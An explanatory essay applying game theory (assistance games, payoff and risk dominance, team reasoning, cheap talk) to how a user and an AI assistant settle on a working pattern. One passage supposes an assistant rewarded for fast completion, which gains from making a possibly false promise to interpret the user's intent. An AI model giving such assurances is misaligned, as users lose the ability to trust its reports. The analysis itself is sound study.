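# Which equilibrium a human and an AI assistant settle into, and why

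## Why more than one working pattern can be stable

Equilibrium selection is the branch of game theory concerned with which outcome players will reach when several are stable. People who work with AI assistants face such a situation. A user who expects her assistant to do exactly what she types will write long, exact instructions, and an assistant that mostly receives such instructions does well by following them to the letter. Another user may state only the goal and leave the rest to an assistant that is good at working out what she wants. Once a pair has settled into either pattern, neither side gains by changing it alone, even if the two would get more done the other way.

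### Games, payoffs and best responses

A game is any situation in which the result for one party, called a player, depends on another player's choices as well as its own. Each player has a set of strategies. A strategy is a full plan of what to do in each situation the player may face, which machine learning researchers call a "policy". For every combination of strategies, each player receives a payoff, a number for how good the result is for that player.

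A person's payoff represents how much she values the result, and an AI system's payoff represents the reward that developers use to train or score it. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, objects that classical game theory assumes every player has the same psychology of beliefs and desires, which does not hold for a human paired with a machine. The objection counts against any theory in which the assistant deliberates about what the user expects. The basic definitions do not require this assumption, since they use only policies and payoffs.

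A best response is the strategy that gives a player the best outcome, given what the other player does. A pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium, or simply an equilibrium, if each is a best response to the other. The equilibrium is strict if a player who changes strategy alone always does worse. If it is not strict, at least one player can drift to another strategy without doing worse. Even in an equilibrium, both players might do better if they changed together, because the definition only considers changes by one player at a time.

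### The assistance game

The usual model of a person with a helpful machine is the assistance game. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set it out under the name in their title, which researchers shorten to CIRL. A human and a robot both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows what it rewards. Formally, the game is a tuple

$$M = \langle S, \{A^H, A^R\}, T, \{\Theta, R\}, P_0, \gamma \rangle.$$

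Here $S$ is the set of states of the world, $A^H$ and $A^R$ are the actions open to the human and the robot, and $T$ gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions. The parameter $\theta$, a member of $\Theta$, describes what the human wants, and $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$ is the reward that both players receive at each step. The starting state and $\theta$ are drawn from the distribution $P_0$, and the factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. The human observes $\theta$ at the start, but the robot does not. At each step both act, and each sees what the other did. The robot's policy can therefore depend only on the history of play, while the human's can also depend on $\theta$.

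Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built a large instance of this in the video game Minecraft. There $\theta$ is the design of a house, which the human can see and the assistant cannot. Both players gain a point for each correct placing or breaking of a block and lose a point for each incorrect one. A simulated human builder working alone finished about 71% of the house with 200 such actions. With the assistant, the builder needed 158 actions and the pair finished about 80%. For this comparison, *AssistanceZero* first fixed the model of the human and then looked for a best response to it, so the question of which of several patterns the two would settle into did not arise.

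A shared reward removes any conflict of interest between the players, but it does not make every habit of working stable, as an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues shows. A human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, while a robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1-\theta$, and the robot starts out thinking every $\theta$ from 0 to 1 equally likely. Suppose the human's $\theta$ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she considers only her own turn, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that expects her to do this concludes that $\theta$ is below one half and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she had made one of each, she would have lost 0.02 on her own turn, but the robot would have inferred an even preference and made 50 of each, worth 50.

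So the pattern in which the human acts as if alone and the robot assumes that she does is not an equilibrium, because the human gains by acting differently. In the equilibrium that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compute, she makes one of each whenever $\theta$ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, roughly 0.45 to 0.55. Stability therefore rules out some patterns, but it often leaves more than one.

### The problem that the CIRL paper deferred

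Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call a policy pair optimal if it maximises the expected sum of discounted rewards. To compute such a pair, they imagine a coordinator who sees everything that both players see and gives each of them a policy. Because $\theta$ is the only private information in the game, this turns the two-player problem into a planning problem for a single decision-maker, which is much easier to solve than cooperative games with hidden information are in general.

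"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" says that computing the optimal policy pair is "not the same as 'solving' a CIRL game", because a real system must also handle coordination problems and strategic uncertainty, which is doubt about what the other player will do. The optimal pair is the best that human and robot can do if they coordinate perfectly before the human learns $\theta$. A footnote adds that a coordination problem arises when several policy pairs are optimal, and leaves the matter to future work. The conclusion says that the computation assumes someone can program both actors, which is "clearly infeasible" when one of them is a person, so an important task for later research is to explain how two independent actors arrive at policies that are best responses to each other.

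*Sequential Optimality and Coordination in Multiagent Systems* (Boutilier, 1999) explains why planners cannot leave coordination until the end. If agents may fail to coordinate once they reach a situation, the value of that situation is unclear, and so is the value of every plan that leads to it. Boutilier's remedy was to include the state of the agents' coordination mechanism in the description of the world, so that they could decide whether to enter a coordination problem or avoid it. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) describes the same gap as information lost when a game is treated as a single planner's problem. For games in which all players receive the same payoff, this treatment preserves the optimal value but loses the information about which of several optimal joint actions the agents will select when they choose separately.

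In a common-payoff game, both players receive the same payoff in every outcome. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) points out that when one player changes policy alone, the result is another pair of policies scored by the same objective. No pair scores higher than an optimal one, so neither player can gain by leaving it, and every optimal pair is an equilibrium. However, an equilibrium can fall well short of the optimum. The 2016 footnote is about ties among optimal pairs and does not cover this case, but the wording of the conclusion does.

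Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, study a human and an assistant who play repeatedly. They list two central challenges: the number of possible policy pairs is exponentially large, and the two players must coordinate on matching strategies although each learns separately. They solve the coordination problem by prescribing a learning procedure for each player. The human computes a joint plan, plays her half of it and rarely switches plans, while the assistant adapts quickly to whatever she is doing. Over $T$ rounds, the pair's total shortfall against about 63% of the value of the best fixed joint policy then grows no faster than roughly $T^{3/4}$, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. If the two also agree beforehand on a code by which the human can signal a change of plan, the rate improves to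 roughly $\sqrt{T}$. Whether they could reach that rate without a prior agreement is an open question. These guarantees hold for a human who follows the prescribed procedure, which ordinary users have not agreed to do.

### The handover example

An invented case, the handover example, shows the difficulty in its simplest form. A woman wants an assistant to prepare a folder of documents for her auditors. She can hand over the whole task, naming the purpose and leaving the details open, or she can dictate the steps. The assistant can interpret her intent or follow her words literally. If she hands over the task and the assistant interprets her intent, she gets the folder with almost no effort, an outcome worth 10. If she dictates the steps and the assistant follows them literally, she gets a good folder but has to write out every step, an outcome worth 8.

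Both kinds of mismatch are worth nothing. If a literal assistant receives only a purpose, it does just the little that the words specify. If an interpreting assistant receives a list of steps, it treats the list as a hint at some larger aim and rearranges files that the user wanted left alone.

**Version 1: shared payoffs (human, assistant)**

| | Assistant interprets | Assistant follows literally |
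|---|---|---|
| Human hands over | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |
| Human dictates | 0, 0 | 8, 8 |

Each row or column is a policy, meaning a habit of giving or reading instructions, and each number is an average result. A cell is a strict equilibrium if each player would do worse by changing policy alone. From "hand over and interpret", a human who switches to dictating falls from 10 to 0, as does an assistant that switches to reading literally. From "dictate and literal", either player who switches alone falls from 8 to 0. Both patterns are therefore strict equilibria. Both players would prefer 10 to 8, but both must change policy to move from the lower pattern to the higher one.

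Version 2 changes one number, the woman's payoff when she hands over and the assistant is literal. In that case the assistant now does damage, say by deleting "old" ledgers that the auditors will ask for. The damage lowers her payoff but not the assistant's reward.

**Version 2: the human alone bears the damage (human, assistant)**

| | Assistant interprets | Assistant follows literally |
|---|---|---|
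| Human hands over | 10, 10 | −12, 0 |
| Human dictates | 0, 0 | 8, 8 |

Either player still loses 10 by switching alone from "hand over and interpret". At "dictate and literal", the assistant still loses 8 by switching alone, but the human now loses 20, going from 8 to −12. Both equilibria are therefore strict again. Version 2 is no longer a common-payoff game, so by the definition above it isn't an assistance game either. It describes an assistant whose developers left out of its reward something that lowers the user's payoff.

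Both versions also have an equilibrium in which each player chooses between the two strategies at random, with fixed probabilities. This equilibrium is not strict, and in Version 1 it gives each player an average payoff of only about 4.4.

The assistant could also adapt, interpreting when the user hands over and following literally when she dictates. In Version 1 such a policy would earn 10 with one kind of user and 8 with the other. If it is added to the table, "dictate and literal" is still an equilibrium, but a fragile one, because the assistant could switch to the adaptive policy without lowering its payoff, and a user who faces an adaptive assistant does better by handing over. The two-by-two table therefore fits cases in which a message does not reveal how its author wants it read. "Archive the old files", for example, might be a complete instruction or shorthand for a wish that takes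 some judgment to carry out. The payoffs can also change. Hila describes users who keep using an AI system in one way as long as enough of its output meets their standard, and who switch when errors convince them that it is unreliable. On that account, a working pattern is stable for as long as experience leaves the payoffs roughly unchanged.

### Ranked patterns and equally good ones

In the handover example, one pattern has a higher payoff than the other. In some other games, several patterns have exactly the same payoff. *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) describes a small game that covers both cases. Two agents have two actions each, and both receive $x$ if they both take their first action, $y$ if they both take their second, and 0 otherwise. If $x > y > 0$, both matching pairs are equilibria, but only the first is optimal.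 Version 1 is this game with $x = 10$ and $y = 8$. If $x = y$, the payoffs give neither agent a reason to prefer one action, and agents who choose at random or by personal bias may well choose different actions.

*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) gives an example of equally good patterns in an assistance game. A human can press a red or a blue button, and a robot then picks up a red or a blue object. Matching the colors feels natural, but reversing them is also an equilibrium. If the human thinks the robot will take the blue button as a request for the red object, she will press blue when she wants red, and the robot does best to pick up the red object.

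Suppose the right object is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, and the human wants each colour half the time. She has four policies (press the matching button, or "straight"; press the opposite one, or "crossed"; always press red; always press blue) and the robot has four of its own, which makes sixteen pairs. Two of them, straight with straight and crossed with crossed, always deliver the right object, and both are strict equilibria. Twelve pairs succeed half the time, no better than if there were no buttons. The remaining two combine a straight human with a crossed robot, or the reverse, and fail every time, even though each player is following half of an optimal plan. The CIRL footnote refers to this tie between the two codes. A better planning algorithm would not break it, since both codes are correct answers to the planning problem. How the buttons get their meaning is a question about conventions,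 and Fisac and colleagues suggest that people tend to converge on whichever code is more salient.

Machines trained separately on the same task often settle into different stable patterns. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* (2026) follows the philosopher David Lewis in defining a convention as a self-sustaining regularity that resolves a coordination problem among alternatives. Its example is Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see one another's cards but not their own and can give only limited hints. Programs that learn Hanabi by self-play, practising with copies of themselves, score well together but fail with partners from a separate training run. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026) likewise reports that independent self-play runs often converge to incompatible conventions, and that human Hanabi players often deal with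 the problem by agreeing to use a published set of conventions.

Some conventions also yield substantially higher returns than others. *ConventionPlay* (2026) detects conventions with a cross-play matrix, a table whose entry $X_{ij}$ is the joint return when policy $i$ plays with policy $j$. Policies that share a convention do well together, and incompatible ones do badly. Version 1 of the handover example is a table of this form, with two policies for each side.

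Claus and Boutilier also tested simple learning programs on such games. Each program estimated the value of its own actions by trial and error, without knowing its partner's aims. When both matching pairs were worth 10, the programs coordinated quickly and reached each of the two equilibria in about half of the trials. In a second game, each agent had three actions. Matching on the first or the third was worth 10, matching on the second was worth only 2, and pairing a first action with a third incurred a penalty. With a penalty of 100, the learners were virtually certain to settle on the pair worth 2, a fifth of what was available, even though they had the same interest throughout. While both were still trying actions at random, the ones that could have led to 10 mostly produced losses, so each learner dropped them.

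### What the proposed predictors look at

Theorists have proposed several ways to predict which equilibrium a pair will reach, each based on different facts about the situation. Payoff dominance selects the equilibrium, if there is one, that gives every player more than any other does, so the relevant numbers in the handover example are the 10 and the 8. Risk dominance depends on what each player would lose by deviating alone, so the −12 in Version 2 enters the calculation. Stochastic stability applies to a long history of play in which players mostly adjust to what they have seen and occasionally make errors. It selects the pattern that is still in place most of the time as errors become very rare. Accounts based on focal points and precedent use facts other than the payoffs, such as which option stands out to both players and what they or others like them have done before. The Stackelberg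 approach depends on who commits first. If developers have trained and fixed an assistant before the user arrives, she chooses her best response to its policy.

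## Payoff dominance and the case for expecting the best pattern

The simplest prediction is that a human and an assistant will settle into whichever pattern is best for both. Formally, if $u_i(s)$ is player $i$'s payoff in equilibrium $s$, then $s$ is payoff-dominant when $u_i(s) > u_i(s')$ for every player $i$ and every other equilibrium $s'$. "Hand over and interpret" meets this condition in both versions of the handover example, because both players get 10 there and at most 8 in any other equilibrium. Mismatch payoffs are not part of the comparison, so the change from 0 to −12 in Version 2 does not affect the prediction. Some games, such as the button example with its two equally good codes, have no payoff-dominant equilibrium.

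### Harsanyi and Selten's ranking

The game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten gave payoff dominance a central place in *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988). They wanted a procedure that would pick exactly one equilibrium in every game, using only the game's mathematical structure and not its history or setting. Their procedure also uses risk dominance, which is based on what a player loses by deviating alone, and the two criteria disagree in Version 2. For two-by-two games with two strict equilibria, they gave payoff dominance absolute priority.

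Gold and Colman (2018), in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*, explain this ranking. Risk matters only to a player who is unsure what the other will do. Harsanyi and Selten thought that if one equilibrium is better for everyone, it is obvious what everyone should do, so this uncertainty does not arise. To get this result, they had to add the payoff-dominance principle, an axiom that rational players choose a payoff-dominant equilibrium whenever one exists. Gold and Colman object that the axiom gives no insight into the behaviour it is meant to explain. Harsanyi and Selten regarded it as a temporary workaround, and Harsanyi later gave it up.

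### The gap in the argument

It may seem odd that anyone would need an axiom for this. In Version 1, the following argument looks sufficient:

1. Both players prefer 10 to 8.
2. Both know all the payoffs, and each knows that the other knows them.
3. Both can therefore see that "hand over and interpret" is the best pattern for each of them.
4. Both are rational: each chooses the strategy that pays most, given what it expects the other to do.
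5. So the human hands over and the assistant interprets.

However, the first four statements can all be true while the fifth is false. Suppose the woman expects the assistant to read literally, and the assistant expects her to dictate. Each does best by acting as expected, so both expectations turn out to be correct, even though both know that the other pattern is worth more.

The argument gives neither player a reason to expect the better choice from the other. The woman has a reason to hand over only if she has a reason to expect the assistant to interpret, and the assistant has a reason to interpret only if it has a reason to expect her to hand over. Gold and Colman describe this as a vicious circle in discussing the Hi-Lo game, the usual name for a game with the payoff structure of Version 1. In experiments almost everyone chooses the high option, so people evidently have some way out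 of the circle, and the puzzle is to say what it is.

One attempt is to treat the partner's choice as a coin toss. In Version 1, handing over then has an expected payoff of 5 and dictating 4, so the woman hands over, and the assistant interprets by the same calculation. Gold and Colman consider this a fallacy because the partner also reasons. If the calculation were sound, the partner would make it too and choose the high option for certain, which contradicts the assumption of even odds. The method also gives a bad result in Version 2. The woman's expected payoff is −1 from handing over and 4 from dictating, so she dictates. The assistant's payoffs have not changed, so it still interprets, and the mismatch leaves both with nothing.

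Level-$k$ theories start from the same guess. A level-0 player chooses at random, a level-1 player makes the best response to a level-0 partner, a level-2 player makes the best response to a level-1 partner, and so on. In Version 1, everyone above level 0 chooses the better pattern. In Version 2, a level-1 human dictates and a level-1 assistant interprets, as before. A level-2 human expects interpretation and hands over, while a level-2 assistant expects dictation and reads literally, which leaves her with −12. Two players at the same level mismatch, however high that level is. These theories may describe how people behave, and experimenters find level 1 most often, then level 2. But Gold and Colman point out that the players' beliefs about each other will often be wrong, so level-$k$ reasoning is not the rational route to the best equilibrium that Harsanyi and Selten were looking for.

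Concern for the other player does not explain why players would settle on the best pattern either. Suppose each player values $\lambda$ times its own payoff plus $1-\lambda$ times the partner's. In Version 1 the two payoffs in each cell are equal, so the table stays the same whatever $\lambda$ is. If developers corrected the assistant's reward in Version 2 so that it fully shared the woman's payoff, including the −12, Version 2 would become a common-payoff game. "Dictate and literal" would still be a strict equilibrium, because switching alone would take the woman from 8 to −12 and the assistant from 8 to 0. Colman (2007) concludes more generally, in *Love is not enough*, that caring about others cannot explain payoff dominance, and that an explanation has to depart radically from the standard assumptions.

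### Team reasoning

The economists Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach made such a departure with their theories of team reasoning, in which a player asks "What should we do?" rather than the standard question of game theory, "What should I do, given what I expect the other to do?" *What Is Team Reasoning?*, a set of lecture notes, gives Bacharach's definition, in which a team reasoner finds the joint plan that would be best for her whole team and then does her share of it.

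In Version 1, a team reasoner therefore compares the four cells of the table, while an individual reasoner compares two rows or two columns. One cell is better than the other three, so the woman hands over and the assistant interprets. If both know that they both reason this way, neither has to predict the other's choice separately.

Bacharach also considered what happens when they do not know this. In his theory, each player is a team reasoner with probability $\omega$. A team reasoner follows the plan with the highest expected payoff for the team, allowing for the chance that the partner is reasoning as an individual. Suppose that the pair's habit so far has been "dictate and literal", and that a player who does not reason as a team member keeps to it. If team reasoners try for the better pattern in Version 1, the expected payoff is

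$$10\,\omega^2 + 8\,(1-\omega)^2.$$

The pair gets 10 if both are team reasoners, 8 if neither is, and 0 if only one is. Keeping to the old habit gives 8 for certain, so trying for the better pattern is worthwhile only if $\omega$ is above 8/9. In Version 2, if the team's payoff is the sum of the two players' payoffs, the threshold rises to 11/12. Even a committed team reasoner should therefore stay with the worse pattern unless the partner is very likely to be a team reasoner too.

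Bacharach's team reasoner may do badly herself, because she acts for the team without being sure that her partner will do the same. Sugden's players reason as a team only if they have some assurance that the others will too, for example from a public announcement or an existing convention. In his later work, a convention qualifies if every player does better under it than she could guarantee herself alone, even if a better convention is available. In Version 1, a player can guarantee herself an average payoff of about 4.4 by choosing at random with the right probabilities, so "dictate and literal", with a payoff of 8, also qualifies. Gold and Colman leave this later version aside because it no longer singles out the payoff-dominant outcome.

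A more basic objection is that team reasoning replaces the question of why the woman should expect interpretation with the question of why she should think of herself and the assistant as a team. Bacharach thought that psychology, not choice, determines whether people think as a team. He supposed that games with a single outcome that is best for everyone tend to make them do so, a claim that experiments can test. For Sugden, people choose whether to think as a team, but rationality does not require them to. The philosopher Susan Hurley argued that a theory of rational choice ought to settle whether the individual or the group should do the choosing. Gold and Colman doubt that it can. Instrumental rationality concerns the best means to an agent's ends, so one has to say who the agent is before applying it. They think that a case for identifying with a group would have to rest on morality.

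Which pattern to predict therefore depends heavily on how users see their assistants. Two colleagues who think of a job as shared can reach the better pattern by team reasoning. A user who regards her assistant as a tool will reason as an individual and ask what it is likely to do with her message. That depends in turn on what it expects from her, so her reasoning is circular. Designing the assistant to work out the best joint plan does not change this unless she knows that it does so and acts accordingly.

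### The coordinator in assistance games

The standard method for solving assistance games gives a similar answer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compute the optimal pair of policies by imagining a coordinator that sees the state of the world and everyone's past actions, but not $\theta$, the human's goal. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and the human a rule $\delta$, which assigns an action to each possible value of $\theta$. The human then takes the action that the rule assigns to the actual value.

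Because the robot knows the rule, it can learn from what she does. If $b(\theta)$ is the probability that it gave to $\theta$ beforehand, its new belief after seeing her take action $a^H$ is

$$b'(\theta) \propto b(\theta)\,\mathbf{1}[\delta(\theta) = a^H],$$

where the last factor is 1 if the rule assigns that action to $\theta$ and 0 if it does not. The robot discards every goal for which she would have acted differently.

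The coordinator's task is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard model of one agent planning without seeing the whole state. Each of its $|S| \cdot |\Theta|$ states combines a state of the world with a value of $\theta$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that for every pair of policies in the original game, the coordinator has a policy that earns the same reward. So at least one optimal pair depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about $\theta$, though finding such a pair can still be very hard.

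In Version 1, a coordinator would look at the four cells, pick the one worth 10, and tell the woman to hand over and the assistant to interpret. This is the team reasoner's calculation, except that the coordinator makes it for both players. The circle disappears because the coordinator has no partner whose choice it must predict.

Developers can train the assistant to play its part in such a plan, but nobody tells a real user the rule for hers, and the robot's inferences are correct only if she follows it. In the paperclip example, when $\theta$ is 0.49, the optimal plan has the human make one paperclip and one staple. A new user who has never heard of the plan makes two staples, because she slightly prefers them. The robot assumes that she is following the plan, concludes that $\theta$ is below 41/92, and makes 90 staples. She ends up with 46.92 instead of the 51 that the plan would have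 given her.

The timing is also unrealistic. The coordinator fixes both policies before the human learns her goal, but most users already have a goal when they come to an assistant, and its developers set its policy without meeting them. The user and the assistant could never have made the agreement that the calculation assumes.

Some psychologists explain human coordination as virtual bargaining, in which people work out what they would agree to if they could negotiate, and then act on it. Gold and Colman answer with the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's remark that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". Even if two players would have agreed on something, that does not give either of them a reason to expect the other to do it. The objection applies equally to the coordinator, if one takes its plan as a prediction. The optimal pair is a good answer to what a human and an assistant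 should agree on, if they get the chance.

### What a promise is worth

Many users do have that chance, since they can talk to the assistant. The woman might write that she will leave the details to it, and the assistant might reply that it will work out what she needs. If each expects the other to keep to this agreement, each does best by keeping to it too. An agreement to play an equilibrium therefore seems to be self-enforcing.

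The game theorist Robert Aumann disputed this in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990). His example is a stag hunt, a game with a better equilibrium that leaves a player worse off if they attempt it alone and a worse one that is safer. Two hunters get 9 each if both go after the stag and 7 each if both go after hares. If only one goes after the stag, that hunter gets nothing and the other gets 8.

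Suppose one hunter promises to go after the stag. If she means it, she wants her partner to do the same, because she will get 9 instead of 0. If she secretly plans to hunt hares, she still wants her partner to go after the stag, because she will get 8 instead of 7. She has a reason to make the promise in both cases, so it doesn't tell her partner what she will do. Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, state that this argument applies when each player, whatever she intends to do herself, strictly prefers that the other make a particular choice.

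Promises are credible in Version 1 of the handover example. An assistant that is going to read literally gets 0 if the woman hands over and 8 if she dictates, so it has no reason to promise falsely that it will interpret. Likewise, a woman who is going to dictate gets 0 from an interpreting assistant and 8 from a literal one, so she has no reason to pretend that she will hand over.

Version 2 gives the same result. A literal assistant still gets 0 if she hands over. She has more reason to care whether the promise is true because she could lose 12, but that loss doesn't give the assistant a reason to make a false one.

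A different change would make the assistant's promise uninformative. Suppose its developers reward it partly for finishing jobs quickly, so that it gets 9 when the woman hands over and it does only what her words specify. Both patterns are still strict equilibria, because the assistant still gets 10 for interpreting a handover. But an assistant that plans to read literally now prefers a handover, at 9, to dictation, at 8. It gains from promising to interpret whether or not it will, so the woman can learn nothing from the promise.

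This problem cannot arise in a two-by-two game with two strict equilibria if the players share all their payoffs. Because "dictate and literal" is a strict equilibrium, the woman loses if she alone switches to handing over, and with shared payoffs the assistant loses exactly as much. A literal assistant therefore never wants her to hand over. For the same reason, a woman who plans to dictate never wants the assistant to stop being literal. Aumann's argument applies only when the two players' payoffs differ, as they do when a reward is badly specified.

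Even where the payoffs meet Aumann's condition, not everyone accepts his conclusion. Joseph Farrell, in *Communication, Coordination, and Nash Equilibrium* (1988), found the argument compelling for players who decide what to do before they decide what to say, but he thought the matter much less clear when they speak first. A user may well write her first message before she has decided how much to leave to the assistant. A trained assistant is closer to the player who decides first, because its training has largely settled how it will read her instructions. Farrell and Matthew Rabin, in *Cheap Talk* (1996), saw the force of Aumann's argument but still expected talk to help players considerably in reaching the better equilibrium. Clark and colleagues add that game theory has no concept of honesty, while some people care about keeping their word. In their experiments, talk helped in a game that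 meets Aumann's condition, but much less than in a similar game that does not.

A credible promise does not guarantee the better pattern either. Clark and colleagues note that adding a round of talk to a game does not remove any of its equilibria. Players may ignore what they hear, or they may sincerely agree on the worse pattern.

Harsanyi and Selten knew of Aumann's argument when they wrote their book, and they treated it as a reason for their axiom. If talk could not bring players to the better equilibrium, they argued, payoff dominance had to belong to the players' idea of rationality "from the very beginning". According to Gold and Colman, the same argument later convinced Harsanyi to abandon the payoff-dominance principle altogether. In *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information*, Harsanyi (1995) measures how strong an incentive each player has to use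 each strategy, estimates from these measures how likely each equilibrium is to emerge, and selects the most likely one. His theory no longer favours an equilibrium merely because everyone would be better off in it.

Aumann's argument is a strong reason to give up payoff dominance for games in general. It is much weaker for an assistance game like Version 1, where the players share their payoffs and can believe each other's promises. The difficulty there is the original circle, which remains whenever the woman and her assistant start work without an agreement.

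## Risk dominance and the cost of a mismatch

Payoff dominance compares only the outcomes in which the two players' choices match, but a player who is unsure of her partner must also consider what she could lose if their choices don't match. *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) illustrates this with a bet. A player who accepts the bet wins $10,000 if another person accepts a similar bet and loses $90,000 if that person declines. Both gain if both accept, yet van Damme and Carlsson believe many people would hesitate, even if the two could talk beforehand. The hesitation is reasonable, because accepting makes money on average only if the other person accepts with probability above 90%.

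Risk dominance, the other criterion in Harsanyi and Selten's theory, takes such costs into account.

### Deviation losses and critical beliefs

A player's deviation loss at an equilibrium is the amount by which her payoff falls if she alone changes strategy. In a two-by-two game with two strict equilibria, the risk-dominant one is the one with the larger product of the two players' deviation losses. The handover example gives these numbers:

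| | Human's loss | Assistant's loss | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1, hand over and interpret | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Version 1, dictate and literal | 8 | 8 | 64 |
| Version 2, hand over and interpret | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Version 2, dictate and literal | 20 | 8 | 160 |

The better pattern is risk-dominant in Version 1, while the worse one is risk-dominant in Version 2. The only loss that differs between the versions is the woman's loss if she alone leaves "dictate and literal", which is 20 in Version 2.

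Because the rule multiplies the losses, we can apply it without comparing the woman's units with the assistant's. If developers doubled every number in the assistant's reward, both products would double and the ranking would stay the same. This is useful in a game between a human and a machine, since the scale of a trained system's reward is arbitrary.

We can also state risk dominance in terms of beliefs. A player's critical belief for an action is how likely the partner must be to make the matching choice for the action to be worth taking. Suppose that in Version 2 the woman thinks the assistant will interpret with probability $p$. Handing over has an expected payoff of $10p - 12(1-p)$ and dictating has one of $8(1-p)$, so handing over is better when $p$ is above 2/3. If the assistant expects her to hand over with probability $q$, its expected payoff is $10q$ from interpreting and $8(1-q)$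 from reading literally, so its critical belief for interpreting is 4/9. In Version 1, both critical beliefs are 4/9.

In general, let player $i$ lose $L_i$ by leaving the first equilibrium alone and $M_i$ by leaving the second. The critical belief for the first equilibrium is then

$$p_i = \frac{M_i}{L_i + M_i}.$$

The first equilibrium is risk-dominant exactly when $p_1 + p_2 < 1$, which is the definition that Yildiz (2024), in *Global Games*, a set of lecture slides, uses for two-by-two games. To see that the two definitions agree, write the condition as $p_1 < 1 - p_2$, or

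$$\frac{M_1}{L_1+M_1} < \frac{L_2}{L_2+M_2}.$$

Multiplying out and cancelling the common term $M_1L_2$ gives $M_1M_2 < L_1L_2$, which is the comparison of products. For "hand over and interpret", the critical beliefs sum to 8/9 in Version 1 and 10/9 in Version 2.

Damage smaller than 12 can also change the result. If a misread handover does the woman damage $d$ and the assistant's reward omits it, the products are 100 and $8(8+d)$. The worse pattern becomes risk-dominant once $d$ is above 4.5, less than half of what she would gain from a successful handover.

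### Where the beliefs come from

Harsanyi and Selten derived risk dominance from an account of how players might form expectations, and van Damme and Carlsson set out that account step by step. An outside observer knows that play will end in one of the two equilibria but not which one. The observer assumes that each player assigns some probability to the partner choosing the first equilibrium and makes a best response to that belief. The observer treats every value of that probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely.

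In Version 2, the woman hands over if she thinks the assistant is more than 2/3 likely to interpret, so the observer predicts a handover with probability 1/3. The assistant interprets if it thinks a handover is more than 4/9 likely, so the observer predicts interpretation with probability 5/9. The players then adopt these forecasts as their starting beliefs. The 5/9 chance of interpretation is below the woman's critical belief of 2/3, so she dictates. The 1/3 chance of a handover is below the assistant's critical belief of 4/9, so it reads literally. In Version 1, both forecasts are 5/9 and both critical beliefs are 4/9, so the players settle into the better pattern.

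A player's forecast for the partner is always one minus the partner's critical belief, so each player chooses the first equilibrium exactly when the two critical beliefs sum to less than one. This procedure lets each player's forecast depend on the partner's payoffs, unlike the coin-toss reasoning that produced a mismatch in Version 2. Its weak point is the starting assumption that all values are equally likely, which van Damme and Carlsson call somewhat ad hoc.

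Machine learning researchers use a related procedure. It starts with players who choose at random and gradually makes them more sensitive to payoffs, so that each takes action $a$ with a probability proportional to $e^{\lambda u(a)}$, where $u(a)$ is the action's expected payoff and $\lambda$ rises from zero. Garrido-Merchán points out that, at a fixed $\lambda$, the players' mutual responses are the fixed point of a self-play loop in which both policies keep the same amount of randomness. Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, use such a procedure to choose a single equilibrium, partly because methods of this kind select risk-dominant equilibria in some general settings.

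In Version 2, the path begins with even odds for both players. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the woman hands over about 35% of the time and the assistant interprets about 46% of the time. At $\lambda = 0.2$, these fall to about 6% and 20%, and the path ends at "dictate and literal". The assistant leans slightly towards interpreting at the start, when it expects a handover half the time, but shifts towards being literal as handovers become rarer.

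### Why shared payoffs favour the better pattern

The two criteria conflict in Version 2, but they cannot do so in a two-by-two game in which the players share every payoff.

Suppose both players receive $A$ from "hand over and interpret" and a smaller amount $B$ from "dictate and literal". Both receive $x$ if she hands over and the assistant reads literally, and $y$ if she dictates and it interprets. At the better equilibrium, the woman loses $A-y$ by switching alone and the assistant loses $A-x$. At the worse one, she loses $B-x$ and it loses $B-y$. The difference between the products is

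$$(A-x)(A-y)-(B-x)(B-y) = (A-B)(A+B-x-y).$$

The first factor is positive because $A$ is larger than $B$. The second is positive because both equilibria are strict, so $A$ and $B$ are each larger than both $x$ and $y$. The better pattern is therefore always risk-dominant, however bad the mismatches are.

The prospect of a large loss from a mismatch makes people cautious, but when both parties bear the loss, it also gives the partner a reason to avoid the mismatch. Suppose developers correct the assistant's reward in Version 2 so that it too receives −12 when it misreads a handover. The woman's critical belief is still 2/3. The assistant's falls from 4/9 to 4/15, because reading a handover literally now leaves it 22 worse off instead of 10. The critical beliefs sum to 14/15, and the products are 220 for the better pattern and 160 for the worse. Likewise, if both people in the bet lost $90,000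 whenever exactly one of them accepted, each would need only a 47% chance that the other accepts.

The advantage narrows as the damage grows. With a shared damage of $d$, the critical beliefs sum to $(16+d)/(18+d)$, which approaches one from below. At $d = 100$, the woman should hand over only if she is about 92% sure that the assistant will interpret, while the assistant should interpret even if it puts the chance of a handover at only 7%. The better pattern is risk-dominant here because the assistant has such a strong reason to interpret. If the woman does not know what the assistant's reward contains, she cannot take that reason into account, and the game looks the same to her as it did before the correction.

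### Costs of effort and costs of a mismatch

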